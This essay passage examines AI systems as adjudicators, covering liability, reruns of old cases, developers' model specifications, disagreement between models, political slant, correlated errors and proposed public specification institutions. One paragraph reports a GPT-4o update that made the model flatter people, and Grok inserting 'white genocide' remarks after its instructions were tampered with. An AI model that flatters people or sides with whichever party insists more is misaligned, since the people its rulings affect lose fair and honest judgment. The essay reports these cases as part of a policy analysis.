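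Somebody would still have to show that the ruling was wrong, which is hard in borderline cases like the Saturday message. Liability can also distort rulings. If the marketplace had to pay buyers it wrongly suspended but not sellers it wrongly turned away, it would save money by clearing more buyers. It should owe compensation for both kinds of mistake.

Insurance would help small deployers pay compensation, and insurers might insist on audits before offering cover. But an AI adjudicator can make the same mistake in thousands of cases at once, and insurers especially dislike losses of that kind. They might refuse to cover them or charge too much, and then the state would probably have to pay, as it did in Australia and the Netherlands.

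### Running the case again

Researchers can rerun an AI's old cases, which they can't do with a judge's, as the example of the messages in clumsy English showed. Defenders of AI adjudication can fairly add that this helps repair harm. If a rerun reveals a fault, the operator can identify the people it probably affected and reopen their cases. When the Pennsylvania judges' corruption came to light, the state's supreme court couldn't tell which of one judge's juvenile rulings had been honest, so it threw out thousands of them.

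Outsiders can do some of this testing too. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the training data, model file and code for a European city's system for scoring welfare recipients, then examined how the model worked. Nobody could examine a magistrate this way, but the journalists needed two years to get the materials, and Loomis never got comparable access. An LLM's answers can also vary between runs, so investigators would have to run each case many times.

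Robodebt's formula was much easier to rerun than an LLM, since anyone with a recipient's payslips could check a debt on a calculator. The department had good evidence within months that the formula was faulty, but kept using it for almost three years because the people who knew couldn't make the department stop.

So it matters who can order a rerun. If only the marketplace can, a suspended buyer depends on the marketplace being willing to look for its own mistakes. A legislature could give the power to an independent tribunal and require suppliers to keep every version of a model for as long as anyone can challenge that version's rulings. The tribunal would also need the power to suspend the system during an investigation. Neither the Australian ombudsman nor the tribunal members who rejected averaging had that power.

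## What if a handful of AI developers write the norms?

An independent tribunal that can rerun old cases can check whether an AI adjudicator treats like cases alike, but it will learn much less about why the system reads a rule one way and not another. Legislatures and marketplaces write rules with vague words such as "harassment" and "reasonable", which an AI system has to interpret before it can rule. Its interpretation depends heavily on choices that a few companies made while building the model.

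Developers now publish some of these choices in model specifications, which set out how a model should behave and resolve conflicts between norms. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. These companies wrote for general-purpose models rather than for courts, but a court that buys such a model gets one already shaped by its developer's training.

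### From a developer's choices to a verdict

A model learns what people tend to mean by "I know where your shop is" from a huge amount of text, before the marketplace gives it a harassment rule. The developer chose that text, almost certainly without considering messages from angry buyers. If most of it came from American websites, the model will probably interpret the message as an American would.

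Developers use the specification during later training. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic data (training text written by an AI) and to rank responses. The ranking works like the training on people's ratings that Sarma criticises, though another model can do the rating. Suppose a shopkeeper asks about a worrying message from a customer. One answer calls it a threat, and the other suggests asking the customer what he meant. If raters usually prefer the first answer, the model learns something about threats that the specification doesn't contain.

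The marketplace adds its own rule last, in the prompt. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within whatever room is left. The marketplace can therefore define harassment as it likes. But if it writes only two sentences, the model has to judge the Saturday message by what it learned earlier.

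OpenAI wants its models to do this kind of gap-filling. It published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, illustrates the danger of reading too literally with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all his files. On the opposite danger, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant can often avoid both dangers by asking the user. An adjudicator is less able to do this, because the people who wrote the rule may be unavailable, and the seller and the buyer will each explain it in their own favour.

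In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document the "most coherent version of itself". The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly thought that judges should read the law as a coherent whole and in its best moral light. His critics pointed out that capable judges disagree about which reading is best. Anthropic's instruction concerns only its own document, but a model that has learned to read one text this way may well read other people's rules the same way.

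Even a careful reader of these documents can't be sure how a model will rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. It also warns that training can accidentally teach something else, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then get unfamiliar cases wrong. Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, and a model built for courts could be one of them. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications. OpenAI has started to do so with a set of test scenarios, but a good average score on those would be weak evidence of how a model rules on harassment.

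### Different readings of the same words

If capable models all interpreted a rule the same way, it would matter less who had trained them. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, using deliberately hard cases. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable values in conflict, such as honesty and kindness. The models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

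They also had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, which is close to what an adjudicator does. All three had the same text in front of them. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often two judges agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.42 means the judges agree in about 71 per cent of cases. A losing party could reasonably complain if the result depended on which company had won the contract, even though experienced human judges might not agree more often on cases this awkward.

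Rewriting the rules can reduce the disagreement. He and colleagues (2025) gave a panel of models 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations and had them apply natural-language rules of the kind developers write. The models became significantly more consistent when the researchers revised the ambiguous rules or told the models how to interpret them, much as courts have conventions for reading statutes. This is encouraging, but someone still has to choose the conventions. Rulings on the Saturday message would become more consistent under either "resolve doubts in favour of the accused" or "resolve doubts in favour of the person who felt threatened".

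### Norms from people nobody authorised

Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote most of Claude's constitution. Colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models also contributed. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and people from departments including research, policy and legal approve the final text. These seem like sensible ways for a company to write a document about its product. But no voter or litigant chose these people, and if a court uses the product, their decisions affect who wins.

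OpenAI acknowledges that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society. It therefore keeps the fixed rules few and lets businesses and users change the rest. This works fairly well for a writing assistant, where a user who dislikes a default can change it, but badly for an adjudicator, because the marketplace sets the instructions and the buyer whose message is being judged can't change anything.

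Judges already rely on private companies for the meaning of words when they look up "vehicle" in a commercial dictionary, and nobody elected the lexicographers. A model plays a similar role when a judge asks it for a definition and then decides for herself. The comparison doesn't justify making the model the adjudicator, because then no judge is left to reject its definition.

Developers also have their own interests. In March 2026, OpenAI listed three goals at the start of the Model Spec, including maintaining its "license to operate", and said that these goals should help settle ambiguities in the rest of the text. A company may need to stay on good terms with governments and the public, but that goal shouldn't influence how a court reads a statute, particularly when a government is a party. The conflict would be more obvious if an AI tribunal had to decide whether training a model on someone's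 novel infringed her copyright. A human judge who owned shares in the model's developer would step aside. The tribunal could switch to another supplier's model, but that supplier would probably want the same ruling.

So far, public oversight has mostly meant disclosure. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the research organisation GovAI, developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must describe the principles they want a model to follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and what it should refuse. GovAI thinks this is meant to help the EU's AI Office assess how developers reduce systemic risks. A regulator could be satisfied with how a developer handles those risks and still have no view on whether the norms suit a housing tribunal. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) say in *Emerging International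 Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on writing model specifications.

### Do the models lean one way?

The worry about developers writing norms without authority is more than theoretical if models have detectable politics, and Americans tend to think they do. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this lean, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived lean.

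People may call an accurate answer slanted when they dislike it, so perceived slant isn't the same as bias. In November 2025, Anthropic tried a different method. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, for example to argue for and against the same policy, and checked whether the two answers were equally thorough. Two Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored between 94 and 97 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic designed the test and used Claude to grade it, so its own models' scores deserve some caution, but two competitors scored higher than Claude in the results it published.

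Cultural slant may matter more for everyday disputes. Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models with those of people in 107 countries on topics such as trust, religion and authority. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to those of that country's people in roughly three-quarters of cases. In the rest, it made no difference or widened the gap.

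The models in all three studies are out of date, and none was ruling on a dispute. A model could write favorably about one party's tax policy and still apply a harassment rule evenly. A useful experiment would keep the Saturday message the same and either change the poster in the seller's window from one party's candidate to the other's or move the exchange from Ohio to Osaka. An AI adjudicator that judged the message fairly in Ohio could still misjudge it in Osaka, where a blunt message to a shopkeeper may be much more unusual.

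### A hundred ambiguous cases

Even norms that everybody had approved would be ambiguous in places, and a single model handles ambiguity very differently from a group of people. Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 disputes, and in 100 of them the seller had reason to be frightened but the buyer meant no harm. The rule is ambiguous in those 100 because it is unclear whether the buyer must have meant to frighten the seller or whether it is enough that a reasonable seller would have been frightened.

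If 100 moderators each take ten disputes, one of them ambiguous, they will split on the ambiguous one. Perhaps 60 will think the effect on the seller is enough and condemn the buyer, while 40 will think intention matters and clear him. This is unfair to somebody, since buyers who did the same thing get opposite results, but the unfairness is visible. Losing buyers can point to the 40 who were cleared, and a supervisor who compares ten of the ambiguous cases has a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing both results. The marketplace then learns that its rule has a gap and can decide what the rule should be.

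A single model might read the rule as being about effect and find that all 100 buyers broke it. Nobody could point to a buyer who was cleared, so the decisions would look consistent. The marketplace would have adopted that reading as its policy without knowing there was a choice to make.

The model may be no worse than the moderators on average. Say the marketplace would have chosen the effect reading if it had thought about it, so that the moderators get 40 cases wrong, and say the model has a 60 per cent chance of landing on the same reading. Its expected number of errors is also 40, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100. In general, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

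σ = √( n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

where n is the number of ambiguous cases, p is the chance of getting any one of them wrong and ρ is the correlation between rulings. With n = 100 and p = 0.4, moderators who decide independently (ρ = 0) have a standard deviation of about 5, and a single model (ρ = 1) has one of about 49. Real moderators train together and talk at lunch, so they fall somewhere in between.

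A defender of AI adjudication can say that supreme courts also impose one reading of the law on all later cases, and that this is the point of having them. But a supreme court knows it is choosing between readings, usually because lower courts have disagreed, and it hears arguments for both before it decides. When one model decides every case, there is no disagreement between courts to show that a choice is being made.

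Operators could create disagreement artificially. They could ask the model to decide each case under the strictest and the most lenient plausible reading, then flag the cases where the answer changes. Or they could run models from several developers and treat a split as a warning. Zhang and colleagues found that where the 12 models disagreed most, OpenAI's models were also several times more likely to break OpenAI's own specification, which suggests that the specification was unclear or contradictory on those points. The instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found in older models would have helped too, because operators could at least tell that a question was hard when a model answered it differently on every run. Engineers who remove that instability without adding another warning may be making the problem worse.

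### Rulings that change overnight, and rulings that never do

A legislature that changes a law normally publishes the new text and the date it takes effect. Changes to a model specification can be nearly as open. OpenAI keeps the old versions online with a list of changes, so Mowshowitz could compare the October 2026 text with its predecessor and report, for instance, that users could now override the rule on controlling an action's side effects, which nobody could override before. But OpenAI doesn't promise to announce every revision, and it said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that it wouldn't write a blog post about each one.

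Publishing the norms doesn't help if the model changes while the text stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model flatter people, a fault the company's tests hadn't caught. An adjudicator with that fault might side with whichever party was more insistent. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI said that someone had altered its instructions without permission. Users noticed both problems quickly because the answers were odd. But they might not notice if an update raised the share of borderline messages that a marketplace's AI condemned from 40 to 55 per cent, because each ruling would look normal.

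The obvious remedy is to stop updating the system, but then the law may stop developing. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, called this danger "technological-legal lock-in" in 2019. Human judges gradually revise the law as attitudes change, whereas a system trained on past rulings repeats them, and the next system then learns from its rulings. For centuries, English courts accepted that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, until the House of Lords abandoned that rule in 1991, in *R v R*. A system trained in 1990 on all the earlier cases would very likely have acquitted the husband and could have cited many precedents.

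Crootof was writing before LLMs, which learn from newspapers, novels and internet arguments as well as from judgments. In 1990, an LLM's training data would have included plenty of people calling the rule barbaric. The models that Huang and colleagues tested on Chinese civil cases made the opposite mistake of applying the new code to old facts. So the operator probably poses a greater risk of lock-in than the training data does. A court that has spent three years testing a model will be reluctant to replace it, and a model that treats the statute book as complete won't prompt anyone to reconsider.

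A better approach would be to allow changes but announce them. Before switching, an operator could run the new version on last year's cases, publish how many rulings would have changed and in what direction, and let someone with authority over the rules decide whether to accept the changes. This isn't technically hard, but it requires a supplier that gives notice and keeps the old version running in the meantime.

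### Asking the public

Developers first responded to the charge that nobody authorised them by consulting the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model on each version. The two models were equally capable and scored about the same on a test of political opinions, but the one trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics.

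Anthropic then added one principle from the exercise, on disability, to the constitution for Claude 3, its main model in 2024. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole list with a new document, and it doesn't seem to have held a comparable public vote on it.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank possible answers to questions on which values differ, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the rules on how ChatGPT treats teenagers as informed by expert guidance. Constantin reports that the company is now asking the public where it disagrees with the October 2026 version of the Spec.

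These exercises are better than nothing, and they have produced a few real changes. But in each one the developer chose the participants and the questions, and decided which answers to adopt. Few people would call a government that only consulted its citizens in this way a democracy. The developers also asked participants how a chatbot should talk to them, but not how it should judge other people's behaviour.

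### Other people's models

If courts in different regions used competing companies' models, rulings on the ambiguous cases would split again, but perhaps not by much. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred models and found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. In the example of the 100 ambiguous cases, a correlation of 0.5 between rulings would still leave a standard deviation of about 35, compared with 49 for one model and 5 for independent moderators.

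Competition among AI developers also benefits whoever buys the models, so a marketplace that wants to go easy on its biggest customers would have more models to choose from. The marketplace's sellers benefit from that competition only if they can leave for another marketplace.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, protect better against unannounced changes. A court could keep the exact version it had tested for as long as it wanted, and outsiders could test the same one. The court could also train the model further on its own rulings. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given up copyright in their specifications, so a court could even rewrite one of them. Still, the court would inherit the developer's choice of training text and most of what the model had learned from it, and putting a rewritten specification in the prompt won't undo all of that.

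States could specify how models behave themselves, and some have begun to. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only LLMs that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. An elected president has a better claim to authority than a company does. But a government is a party to many of the disputes that courts hear, and independent courts exist to prevent a party from writing the judge's instructions. Switzerland offers a more modest example. In 2025, two of its federal universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights and documented training data. It was some way behind the best commercial models, but a court may not need the best model to apply parking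 rules.

### Model Specification Institutions

Gillian Hadfield and two computer scientists, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, have proposed a new kind of public body, a Model Specification Institution, to specify the norms. The idea follows from Hadfield's theory that a group needs one recognised source of classifications. If AI agents are going to buy, sell and hire on people's behalf, the agents need such a source too, and it has to respond as fast as they work.

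The institution would start with citizens' assemblies, expert panels, juries or oversight boards. A community would set the rules for selecting their members through its own democratic procedures, as the law sets how courts choose jurors. Developers would not pick the members, which is the main difference from the exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI ran. The groups would write and maintain a shared specification and produce example rulings. The institution would use these rulings to build a reward model, a program that scores an agent's behaviour by how well it fits the groups' judgments. Developers could use the examples and the scores in training.

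The last part is a live service that an agent can ask for a classification while it is working, when it isn't sure whether an act is acceptable. The question may go to a human jury, or the service may return a prediction of what such a jury would say. To keep the predictions accurate, the institution regularly puts actual cases before juries and compares their answers with the predicted ones.

In one of their examples, a retailer's AI agent chooses among thousands of suppliers, and a local politician writes to the retailer urging it to drop one of them. If a retailers' association has set up an institution whose specification tells agents to resist political pressure, the agent can work out for itself that it shouldn't drop a supplier for opposing the politician's re-election. The right response is less clear if the politician complains that the supplier treats its workers unfairly. That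 might be pressure, or it might be a fact that any decent buyer would want to know, and whether a court has ruled on it may matter. The agent would look for similar example rulings and, if there weren't any, ask the service.

Joining the association's institution would be voluntary. For matters that a community doesn't want to leave optional, a state could run an institution and require agents to follow its rules. Its service might confirm that a court order is genuine, and representative juries might rule on doubtful conduct, such as a supplier's offer to pay the agent in cryptocurrency.

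In principle, the design guards well against the first danger, unauthorised norms, because the panels' authority comes from the community. But the association's rules would affect suppliers, who have no vote in a retailers' association. An agent in Texas may also be dealing with a supplier in Norway, so somebody has to decide whose jury counts. And the predictions would come from a model that some company had trained, so its slant could return wherever juries hadn't recently checked it.

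The design does less to prevent uniformity, partly by intention, since Hadfield's theory calls for one classification per community. Different communities could still adopt different rules, but within a community the predictor would settle all 100 ambiguous cases the same way, just as a commercial model would. The proposal could make more use of its real juries here. If 12 jurors split seven to five over whether intention matters, the institution learns that the rule is ambiguous. It could publish the votes along with the verdicts, and the service could flag close questions to agents as ones a person should decide.

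Regular jury checks are a good defence against silent change. Suppose the predictor normally agrees with juries 95 per cent of the time and the institution tests it on 200 random cases a month. The institution should see about 10 disagreements. If an update cuts agreement to 90 per cent, it should see about 20, which is usually enough to detect the change. The checks also protect against frozen law, because jurors bring current attitudes. As with the marketplace's random checks, the jurors mustn't see the prediction before they decide.

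### Who would pay, and who would obey?

A jury of 12 people who each spend half an hour on a case at $20 an hour costs $120. No agent would pay that to find out whether it may accept a discount. Having juries check 200 cases a month would cost $24,000, or 2.4 cents per question if the service answered a million questions in that time. Large retailers could easily afford this, but tenants' groups and small towns would have difficulty paying for an institution of their own. The richest communities might therefore end up with the most carefully maintained norms.

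Developers could pay instead, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. Meta funded the board through a trust, starting with $130 million, so that the company couldn't simply cut off the money. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board's policy recommendations are only advice. A board with the same powers over an AI developer could correct particular rulings, but the developer would still control the specification.

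Getting companies to obey an institution is harder than funding it. By Hadfield's own account, a member of a group follows its classifier because she expects the others to. The first retailer to let the institution overrule its agents loses some cheap suppliers and gains little, while the tenth joins a group whose members all refuse to deal with cheats. Someone has to bring in the first members, perhaps a trade association that already sets standards or a government that requires its contractors to join.

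The developers would have to cooperate as well. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's Model Spec remains the only source of "root-level" instructions, which neither businesses nor users can override. A public institution's ruling would reach an OpenAI model as an instruction from the business using it, or as evidence about what the law requires. If the ruling conflicted with one of OpenAI's root-level rules, OpenAI's rule would take precedence. A large market such as the European Union could probably force a developer to change that order by law. If a small country tried, the developer might stop selling there instead.
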